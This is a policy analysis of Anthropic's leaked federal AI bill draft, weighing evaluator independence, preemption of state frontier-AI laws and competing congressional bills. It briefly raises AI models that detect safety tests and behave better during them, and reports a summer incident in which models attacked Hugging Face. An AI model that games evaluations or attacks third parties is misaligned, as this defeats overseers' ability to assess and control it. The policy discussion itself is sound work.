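AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had considered a payment rule like the draft's nine months before the draft leaked. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who thinks AI companies should not assess their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that payment should not depend on an audit's results, but that this was not sufficient, because an auditor might still suspect that future work or continued access to the company depended on favourable findings.

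Brundage and colleagues also wanted lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and people to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They proposed standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. They also wanted audit firms to avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other professions typically cap one client's share at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, for equal fees, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10. There may not be enough frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues accepted that AI might need a higher limit.

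Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and strict standards would protect those organisations from cheaper competitors. But the paper also calls for urgent research into alternatives to payment by the audited company, which would change how evaluators are funded.

Consulting is another source of conflict. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warned that people who both audit and consult have a serious conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues noted that Anthropic has worked with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to set up an evaluation practice. Under self-certification, a firm like that would largely judge its own independence.

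### The FRONTIER Act's licences

The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, is much stricter about evaluators, which it calls independent verification organizations.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Evaluator registers with Commerce and certifies itself | Evaluator must obtain a licence from Commerce |
| Methods | No standards | Applicant submits its methods, and Commerce must find every part of the plan adequate |
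| Independence | Payment may not depend on results | Applicant must demonstrate independence from the AI industry and report its funding |
| Choice of evaluator | Developer chooses | Developer chooses among licensed evaluators |
| Frequency | Every 180 days | At least every six months, with extra assessments if Commerce orders them |
| Reports to Commerce | Imminent enumerated risk, within 72 hours of finishing the assessment | Every assessment report, plus any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying it |
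| Removal | No licence to revoke | Commerce must revoke the licence on any of several grounds |

The revocation rules would change the cheap evaluator's incentives. If a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection against a catastrophe, the evaluator would lose its licence and all its clients. It could keep the licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An evaluator that found the virus problem at Larkfield would therefore have a strong reason to put it in writing.

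Under the bill, if new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator would have seven days to tell Commerce and the developer. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days.

But the bill lets developers choose their own evaluators, which was the root cause of the trouble in Gujarat. Its express ban on payment by results applies to a separate yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan, and those auditors need no licence. Licensed evaluators would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody proved wilful misconduct, so they would have less reason to be careful. A developer would need a licensed evaluator only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The upper tier in Anthropic's draft starts at $500 million in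 revenue.

The sponsors evidently expected some of these problems. Their bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the evaluator market and any threats to evaluators' independence.

### When the evaluator is the government's main source

Lax evaluation would do more harm under the draft because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the government would have few other ways of learning what was happening inside a company.

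If an evaluator raises a false alarm, Commerce's staff and then a judge will review the evidence, and the company's lawyers will point out the errors. But probably nobody will review the mistake if the evaluator misses or plays down a danger, because Commerce will never hear about it.

Invented numbers can show how much the evaluator's care matters. Suppose a careful evaluator would report 80 per cent of dangerous models and Commerce would win half of the resulting court cases, so the government would stop 40 per cent of dangerous models. If a lax evaluator reported only 20 per cent, the government would stop 10 per cent. Even if Congress rewrote the court rules so that Commerce always won, the government would stop only 20 per cent, because lower thresholds and a more willing judge cannot help with models that nobody reports.

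The draft would give Commerce some other information by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Outside researchers can also test a model once it is on sale. But an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, and outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act has a better safeguard because it would let Commerce order a new assessment just to check an earlier one's findings.

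### The case for registration

Cimino listed the main criticisms as preemption, model blocking, risk thresholds and updates, but did not list evaluators' licences separately. He mentioned evaluators only in passing, under preemption. Mowshowitz quoted him as saying that states should keep a role in setting standards for them. There is still a reasonable case for registering evaluators without licensing them, partly on grounds of speed.

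Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write its licensing rules. Developers would then have at least a year after Commerce first licensed an evaluator with capacity to take a client. If Commerce took the full 180 days, the first compulsory assessment might be about 18 months away, even if it handled applications without delay. If Commerce licensed nobody, the requirement would never take effect, so an administration that disliked AI regulation could block it by doing nothing. It could also license only evaluators it liked. After its dealings with the Commerce Department that summer, Anthropic had some reason to worry about giving officials that choice.

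Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues said that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Kalkar and colleagues wrote that much of the knowledge needed to design a good system of evaluators does not exist yet, so early rules might lock in poor methods. Bullock's prediction is weaker while evaluators are scarce, because an evaluator with a waiting list has no need to cut corners to win clients. But self-certification would shorten the waiting lists by letting in people who had never evaluated a frontier model.

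These are good reasons for a low entry bar in the first year or two, but poor reasons for omitting a way to remove bad evaluators or a rule against auditing a company while advising it, since neither needs many extra experts. Brundage and colleagues suggested letting recent employees of AI companies work as specialist subcontractors while someone more independent led the audit. Even before the science is settled, Commerce could also assign registered evaluators at random, as the Gujarat experiment did. In September 2026, California decided that evaluators seeking official status must demonstrate their expertise, independence and methods to a state agency, although it does not require developers to hire them.

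Anthropic's own June proposal offered a sensible way to combine speed with quality, in which developers would start using evaluators while governments and industry worked on standards "in parallel". A bill could do this by accepting self-certified evaluators at first and requiring licences from a fixed date. The draft has no such date and would not let Commerce set the standards later.

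## Overriding state law without a federal body that sets standards

The draft would also stop states from setting the standards that Commerce could not set. A federal law that overrides state law often lets an agency write rules in the states' place and revise them as the field changes. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could tighten the rules, by passing another law.

### What states would lose and keep

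States would lose the power to make their own rules for AI developers on public disclosure of risk, outside evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents. Hashim noted that their legislatures and courts also could not suspend a model on the grounds that it might cause a catastrophe. States would keep their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection, and on how companies use AI. According to Cimino's statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced, they would also keep their whistleblower laws and their common law on liability (the judge-made rules under which injured people sue for damages).

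The list of state laws that would survive is longer than the list of those that would be overridden, but the overridden rules make up most of what states have done about frontier AI. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom had vetoed. Because SB 53 works mainly through disclosure, overriding its disclosure rules would leave little of it in force.

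California could no longer enforce SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports for new models, and the reporting of serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Its attorney general would lose the power to seek fines of up to $1 million for violations of those rules. The whistleblower protections, which *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) lists among the law's requirements, would survive. So would the law's provision for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

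The draft would override almost all of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act's duties resemble California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and write rules for them. The draft would leave that office in place with almost nothing to do. New York would keep even less of its law than California because RAISE has no whistleblower section like California's.

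In Illinois, Anthropic's draft would replace the annual audits due under SB 315 with twice-yearly assessments by self-certified evaluators. Developers might face more frequent but easier checks, and Illinois could not respond by requiring better auditors. The draft would leave in place any protections the Illinois law gives whistleblowers.

The draft contains a national version of most of these states' protections, but people there could no longer turn to their own legislature for stricter ones.

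### The FRONTIER Act's preemption

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would treat the three state laws much the same way. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force. States would keep their generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, rules for the people and businesses that use AI, and control over what their own agencies buy.

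This clause was narrower than the one in the June discussion draft, which would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call reported that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the June text would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The document also said that the three frontier safety laws would be "federalized", but did not explain how that differed from preempting them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn a floor into a federal ceiling. LawAI called the June text the best federal framework anyone had introduced, but said Congress should not pass it as it stood. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

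The June clause would have expired after three years. Trahan's summary of the July bill describes the new clause's scope and exceptions in some detail but gives no expiry date, so the sponsors seem to have dropped the time limit when they narrowed the clause. This is a drawback, because an expiry date forces Congress to either revisit the subject or let the states regain their powers.

Anthropic's draft goes further than July's FRONTIER Act by stopping states from suspending models. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe only through emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce, but state courts could still hear cases against dangerous models and state legislatures could still ban their release. New York's legislature passed such a ban in June 2025. Its version of RAISE barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable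 risk of critical harm, but the final law left this out. Anthropic's draft would probably prevent New York from passing a similar ban again.

The House bill would also let states help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general who opted in would receive developers' incident reports and could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. California would lose most of its own law, but its officials would still learn about incidents and could sue if the US Attorney General did not. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft say that incident reports would go to the Commerce Department, and they mention no such role for the states.

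### Rules that only Congress could change

Most laws that regulate a technical subject leave the details to an agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, collects comments from companies and the public, and issues a final rule that binds companies much as a statute does. Anyone the rule harms can challenge it in court. Issuing a rule often takes a year or more, but it does not require a majority in both houses of Congress or the president's signature.

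Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator of frontier AI without letting it set rules on the most important questions. As Hashim pointed out, the department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. It also could not change the rules if the incident reports it received showed that they were too weak.

The bill that Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would have to review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for evaluators' assessments, and would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

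The House bill also requires a company's measures against catastrophe to be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is vague, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree about how to apply it. But they would have to assess the model itself, not only whether the company followed its own plan.

Suppose that in 2028 researchers find a reliable way to detect when a model recognises a safety test and behaves better as a result. The method is expensive, and Larkfield's evaluator does not use it. Without a federal override, Illinois could require auditors to adopt it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could add it to the minimum requirements for assessments. Under Anthropic's draft, Illinois could not require it because the subject would be reserved for the federal government. Commerce could recommend the method, but Larkfield could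 ignore the recommendation because Congress had not given the department the power to require it.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the amount of computing that makes a model a frontier model, but not lower it. The bill initially sets that amount at 10^26 operations. If better techniques let a company train a dangerous model with half that amount, only Congress could bring it under the law. Anthropic's draft would cover that model from the start, because its threshold is 10^25.

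### Purser's condition and Hashim's warning

Nat Purser of the audit nonprofit AVERI did not rule out preemption but said that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

This argument holds even if states are poor regulators, because states have been the ones updating the rules. California, New York and Illinois produced three frontier safety laws in about a year. New York added an oversight office to California's model, and Illinois added audits. Congress passed no comparable law in that time. A federal law that ended this process without replacing it would freeze the rules at what lawmakers understood when they voted.

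A year before the leak, Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned in *AI Federalism* (2025) that dividing authority over AI between the states and the federal government was too complex to resolve "in a single stroke". Anthropic's draft would try to do that, at least for disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

After the summer's incidents, Congress seemed unusually open to regulating AI, and stronger state laws were on the way. Hashim also feared that passing a weak federal law at that moment would block those state laws and forestall stronger federal rules.

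The history of chemical regulation supports this fear. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos, which showed how little the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the agency do. Congress did not thoroughly revise the act until 2016. Lawmakers can move faster after a disaster, as they did when they passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy, but a law against catastrophic risk is supposed to prevent the disaster.

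A first federal law could also make a second one easier to pass. Evaluators' findings and incident reports would give Congress evidence it now lacks, and a department with responsibility for AI might ask for more power. So the draft would not necessarily prevent stronger regulation. Still, Anthropic cannot easily dismiss the risk, because even a three-year wait for an amendment would be too long if its co-founder Jack Clark is right about how soon AI will be able to improve itself.

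### A narrow override for a strong standard

Cimino said the override should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and the accompanying national policy should be "generally stronger and broader" than individual states could provide. He thought common federal standards made sense for disclosing test results and reporting incidents. Obernolte and Trahan had made a similar case for their June draft, writing in an op-ed that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

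The draft might well pass Cimino's test on the day it took effect. Its lower computing threshold, regular outside evaluations and provisions on containment failures and automated AI research would go beyond SB 53. People in a state with no frontier AI law would clearly gain. The comparison could be quite different after three years. Without the override, the states would have kept revising their laws, while the federal rules would probably have stayed the same.

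The override is much narrower than the 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI altogether. It would leave state laws on chatbots for children in place, for example. But it would remove most of SB 53 and nearly all of RAISE.

Cimino also said that the text favours the states wherever it is ambiguous. If California required developers to warn customers that a coding model might attack other companies' computers, for example, a judge could treat the law as consumer protection, which the draft leaves to the states, or as disclosure of risk, which it does not. Under the draft, the judge should side with California. This rule would not protect a state law on evaluators, because the draft unambiguously bans such laws.

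Yet Cimino said Anthropic wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. California was already looking into shutdowns, and Newsom had set a deadline of 16 November for a study of a "kill switch" for frontier AI, according to Rijo at the news site PPC Land. The draft's wording on evaluators contradicts the intention Cimino described, and Anthropic admitted that its language on preemption was "not precise enough", Stanciuc reported.

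If Anthropic corrected the text to match, states could set the standards that the Commerce Department could not. California's new requirements for evaluators might spread to the rest of the country. Developers would then face different evaluation rules in different states, the main problem preemption was supposed to solve. A federal agency with the power to set standards would avoid this.

### Nuclear plants and medical devices

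Cimino's two precedents, the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices, show that Congress can take safety regulation away from the states without leaving the public unprotected, but in both cases Congress gave that responsibility to a powerful agency.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor, writes binding safety rules and stations its own inspectors at the plants. It can close a plant without going to court first. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it required changes at reactors across the country without waiting for Congress to rewrite the Atomic Energy Act.

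Medical devices are regulated similarly. The Food and Drug Administration must approve most high-risk devices before anyone can sell them, and the Supreme Court noted in 2008 that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. Federal law generally bars states from adding their own safety requirements, but the agency can exempt a stricter state rule. Anthropic's draft would not require approval before release or have a federal agency set standards.

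In one respect, the draft leaves more state law in place than the medical device law does. In the same 2008 case, the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to sue the maker of an approved device over its design. The draft would preserve state common law on liability, so people harmed by a model could still sue. The threat of large damages might push a developer to be more careful than the federal rules require. But it is a weak safeguard against the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

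Air pollution law is another model. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, accepted that preemption can be appropriate but said that good examples are narrow and "often paired with strong federal protections". It pointed to the Clean Air Act, under which federal standards are a baseline and states may adopt stronger ones. That is true for factories and power plants, but the act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. California can ask for a waiver, and other states can then copy its rules. Congress could make a similar exception for one state's AI laws. That state could try stricter rules, and developers would face at most two sets of rules instead of fifty.

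Mowshowitz denied that the draft contained a strong federal standard, though he did not dispute that such a standard could justify preemption. The precedents of nuclear power and medical devices support him, because in both fields a federal agency decides how safe a product has to be. Anthropic's draft would require plans, reports and evaluations, but it would not set a required level of safety for models or let Commerce set one.

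### The votes in Congress

Cimino's most practical argument was that some members of Congress had "deep reservations" about passing a bill that did not constrain regulation "at either the state or federal level". Anthropic could reasonably take into account that a bill without preemption might therefore fail, and that a moderate law would do more good than a strong bill that never passed.

This explains why a bill might include preemption, but not why it should also deny Commerce the power to write rules. Cimino's wording implies that these members want limits on the states or on the federal government, while the draft has both. The FRONTIER Act combined preemption with federal rule-making, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. This shows that some Republicans who wanted preemption would accept a federal rule-maker in the same bill, though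 it does not prove the House bill could pass.

Fear of a hostile administration would be a better reason to hesitate, though Cimino did not give it in this context. But rule-making is much safer than June's export-control order, because officials have to publish a proposal, answer objections and defend the result in court. The rule also normally applies to every company in the same position.

Cimino recognised the problem of updating the law as one of the main criticisms of the draft. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the problems other than preemption. That answer is reasonable while Congress has yet to consider the text, but it would not help once the text became law, because any new proposal from Anthropic would need another act of Congress.

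The bill could instead let Commerce tighten the rules but not loosen them. Congress would set the minimum, and the department could add requirements for evaluators or safety plans after public comment and subject to court review. A hostile administration could still write a burdensome rule, but it could not use this power to remove protections. The FRONTIER Act already gives officials a one-way power to change its computing threshold, but only to cover fewer models.

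## What lawmakers objected to

Alex Bores, the New York assembly member behind the RAISE Act, criticised Anthropic's draft in a post on 16 October, the day Politico reported on it. Hashim cited the post as an example of the reaction from AI safety advocates. Bores had a direct stake, because the draft would override almost all of the RAISE Act.

Members of Congress made their wishes clearest in the bills they were negotiating and writing that autumn. Many Democrats wanted to keep state laws, while some members would not vote for a federal law that left those laws in place. Anthropic's draft had to overcome objections from both groups.

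### State legislators

State lawmakers were fighting preemption long before the leak. In March 2026 the Trump administration called on Congress to stop states from enforcing certain safety and discrimination rules for AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026), lawmakers in the states with the most advanced AI laws criticised the plan, which put the federal government in conflict with both Republican and Democratic states.

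Only some of their complaints apply to Anthropic's draft. The White House plan threatened laws like the one Colorado passed in 2024, which requires companies to tell people when they use AI to make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Anthropic's draft would leave such laws alone because they deal with civil rights and the use of AI. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois could make the same complaint about both proposals, since their states had passed safety rules for AI developers. The draft would therefore have upset lawmakers in fewer states than the White House plan did, but those states had done the most about catastrophic risk.

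### The Democrats' disagreement over state law

Some Democrats in Congress had already agreed to override state law. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia joined three Republicans in introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Peters was supporting a bill that would displace much of his own state's SB 53.

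The June discussion draft ran to nearly 300 pages and drew heavy criticism for its preemption clause, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the later bill. By July, these Democrats had obtained a narrower preemption clause, licensed evaluators and a federal rule-maker in exchange for their support.

In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a similar bargain with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that their draft would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models and place a duty of care on AI companies. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. It can cover dangers nobody foresaw when the law passed, because a court asks what a careful company would have done in the circumstances.

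Other Democrats had rejected preemption proposals because they wanted to protect existing state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, criticised the June draft's preemption clause.

Democrats like Trahan and Klobuchar wanted to know what they would get in return for overriding state rules. Democrats who had sponsored the FRONTIER Act could hardly object in principle to overriding state rules on incident reports, since their own bill did so. But that bill also included licences and a federal rule-maker, which Anthropic's draft lacked. The draft had better provisions on security and containment failure, but Democrats could ask for those without giving up the licences. Democrats who rejected every override had even less reason to support the draft.

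### The members who insisted on preemption

Cimino said some members had deep reservations about a law that constrained neither the states nor the federal government, but he did not name them. President Trump was the best-known advocate of preemption. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. That effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. An act of Congress would give opponents of state AI laws a much firmer legal basis than an executive order.

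Broadband Breakfast noted that some of Trump's "MAGA" supporters in the Republican Party opposed his order, as did Democrats. Nearly every Republican senator had voted in 2025 to drop the proposal to stop states from regulating AI. A preemption clause that only set one national rule for incident reports would be much narrower than that proposal, and could attract Republicans who had rejected it.

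Anthropic's draft would have given the strongest supporters of preemption only part of what they wanted. States could still have enforced their rules on discrimination, which the White House had wanted to prevent. The draft's main concession to opponents of regulation was to give the Commerce Department less power than the FRONTIER Act would have. That might have pleased members who distrusted federal agencies, but it would not have helped those who mainly objected to Colorado's law on AI discrimination.

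Before the midterm elections, Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster (prolonging debate to block a vote). Even with every Republican's support, such a bill needed seven other senators. Broadband Breakfast therefore considered the June draft, which had a Democratic co-author, the Republicans' most viable route to federal AI rules before the elections.

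By September the Senate talks looked more promising. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said the bill by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Lawmakers had just heard a departing Anthropic researcher warn that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

According to a report relayed by Newsquawk, disagreements with Anthropic stalled the senators' talks. If Gold's sources were right, this held up the only AI safety bill that could have become law in 2026. Safety advocates might not regret the delay, because that bill would have overridden state laws too, and Democrats could ask for more after the elections.

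### A company writing its own regulation

Companies and advocacy groups often give congressional offices text for bills. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill on derivatives trading. A version of that bill became law the following year. Cimino's account suggests that at least some offices were willing to receive bill text from Anthropic.

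Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision to circulate the draft because of what the draft contained. He wrote that the company seemed content with a compromise he would now find unacceptable "even if the terms were good", and he thought the terms were bad. His argument doesn't rule out a company circulating a strong bill.

A better objection to the secrecy is that a member could have introduced the draft without revealing who wrote it, since it was marked confidential and did not mention Anthropic. Other members would then have debated how hard it should be to halt a model without knowing that a company with its own models had proposed the test. By 20 October Anthropic's authorship was public, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company, "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab", as on the defensive. Any member who introduced the text after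 that would have had to defend its origin as well as its terms.

### How the midterms changed the bargaining

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, and its supporters must introduce it again. That leaves only a few weeks to enact the July version of the FRONTIER Act or any bill the Senate negotiators introduce before the new year.

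In the new Congress, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had held out for a larger government role in reviewing models. She is in line to replace Cruz as chair and may soon decide which AI bills the committee considers.

The election gave Democrats more to gain by refusing preemption. Before it, refusing probably meant no federal law, because Republican leaders controlled the schedule and could decline to bring up a bill that left state laws alone. Now a Democrat can wait until January and help write a bill on better terms. Republicans who want preemption have reason to make a deal before then, since they are likely to get worse terms afterwards.

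Democrats still cannot pass a law by themselves. They will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. A bill that leaves every state law in place could pass the House and then fail in the Senate or be vetoed. Supporters of preemption no longer control the schedule, but they can still block a bill, so a final compromise might well preempt some state laws.

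Public opinion may make it politically riskier to block a bill. A poll published by Transformer, the news site Hashim writes for, found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. In the same series of articles, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, argued that his party should respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Trahan told Democrats that they could not wait until the 2028 presidential election to deliver the protections voters wanted. Both saw a political risk in doing nothing, though they could still disagree about state laws.

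### The three proposals in December

By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI to consider, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

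None of the three would override stronger state laws, so federal law would set a minimum standard. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

Trahan's position has changed the most. Her June and July versions both overrode state laws, but her December version does not. Obernolte, who led the original bill with her, is not formally part of the new one, though Trahan has said they are still talking. The new bill has no Republican sponsor, which fits Cimino's warning that some members will not support a bill without preemption, although Obernolte may have had other reasons.

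The election and the summer's incidents probably made it easier for Democrats to drop preemption. The incidents had made AI safety a more urgent political issue before the vote. Hashim and colleagues do not connect any of the three bills to the leak of Anthropic's draft.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
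| Who tests the models | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluators | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Government may block dangerous models | Developer needs approval before release | Commerce Secretary may block a release and issue emergency halting orders |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Main weakness | No binding federal safety standards | Officials could delay or refuse approval without good reason | Most measures start after 18 months |

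Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It has no binding safety standards, a weakness similar to one of the main faults critics found in Anthropic's draft. But it would let California or Illinois set stricter rules, whereas Anthropic's draft would stop states from making up for weak federal rules on evaluation. People in a state with no AI safety law would still have to rely on other states to make developers more careful.

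Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Larkfield, the hypothetical company whose model can explain how to grow a virus, would have to get approval before selling the model. Under Anthropic's draft, Larkfield could sell it until Commerce persuaded a judge to stop the sales. Hashim and colleagues said the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models.

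A licence also gives officials a great deal of power, which was Anthropic's main worry after the summer. An official with a grudge against Larkfield could hurt it without having to prove anything in court, since delaying its application by a month would cost the company $1.2 billion in sales. Firm deadlines and a quick right of appeal would reduce this danger without letting companies release models before they are approved.

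Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the text followed about two weeks later. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Because developers would neither choose nor pay the evaluators, evaluators would not compete to offer them the easiest assessment.

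The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have escaped responsibility for the summer's hack of Hugging Face simply by showing that it never meant its models to attack anyone. The rule would cover small harms as well as catastrophes, so it would give companies a reason to prevent incidents far below the 50-person threshold in Anthropic's draft.

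The SAFE AI Act is also the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The office could also limit what goes into developing a model and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. In October, Anthropic was still working out whether Amodei's ideas about pacing could become policy language. Less than two months later, three members of Congress had written a version of them into a bill.

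The bill's biggest problem is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Trump signed the bill on the first day of the new Congress, those measures would not apply until July 2028, well after the date Jack Clark has suggested for self-improving AI. Until the evaluators were in place, the Secretary would have much less information for deciding which models to halt.

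## What Silicon Valley critics objected to

Few named investors, founders or rival executives criticised the text of Anthropic's draft. When Gold reported on the backlash on 20 October, most of the bill's detailed critics were safety advocates, and Stanciuc attributed the days of criticism to the same community. Silicon Valley's main complaints are about Anthropic's wider campaign for regulation, and most predate the draft. The leaked text lets readers check those complaints against actual provisions.

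### The critics and their commercial interests

The best-known critic is David Sacks, who co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and was President Trump's AI adviser until 2026. On 14 October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging startups. But Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI board member, defended Anthropic, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

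In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker's firm, Atreides Management, had co-led a $1.1 billion investment in the AI chipmaker Cerebras. He said people he trusted, whom he did not name, had told him Amodei had said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, which he said was making business harder for AI companies.

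The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which makes its money by investing in startups, has long opposed much AI regulation. Its founders called bad government policies "the #1 threat to Little Tech", meaning startups, in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). The firm later helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), along with the startup investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee started in 2025 with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The committee had campaigned for a single national framework in place of differing state laws, so it might have welcomed part of Anthropic's draft.

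Anthropic was spending heavily on the other side, and had given $40 million to Public First Action by September, according to Earle (2026) in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Groups affiliated with the company put $10 million behind Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, in a Democratic primary that he lost after Leading the Future attacked him. Despite this support, Bores criticised Anthropic's draft on the day it leaked.

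Rival developers also have an obvious interest in the draft. The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* that OpenAI and Google disagreed with Anthropic over a Massachusetts proposal to require outside evaluations. Anthropic's draft would have imposed a similar duty on its rivals nationwide.

### Whether a company should write the law that governs it

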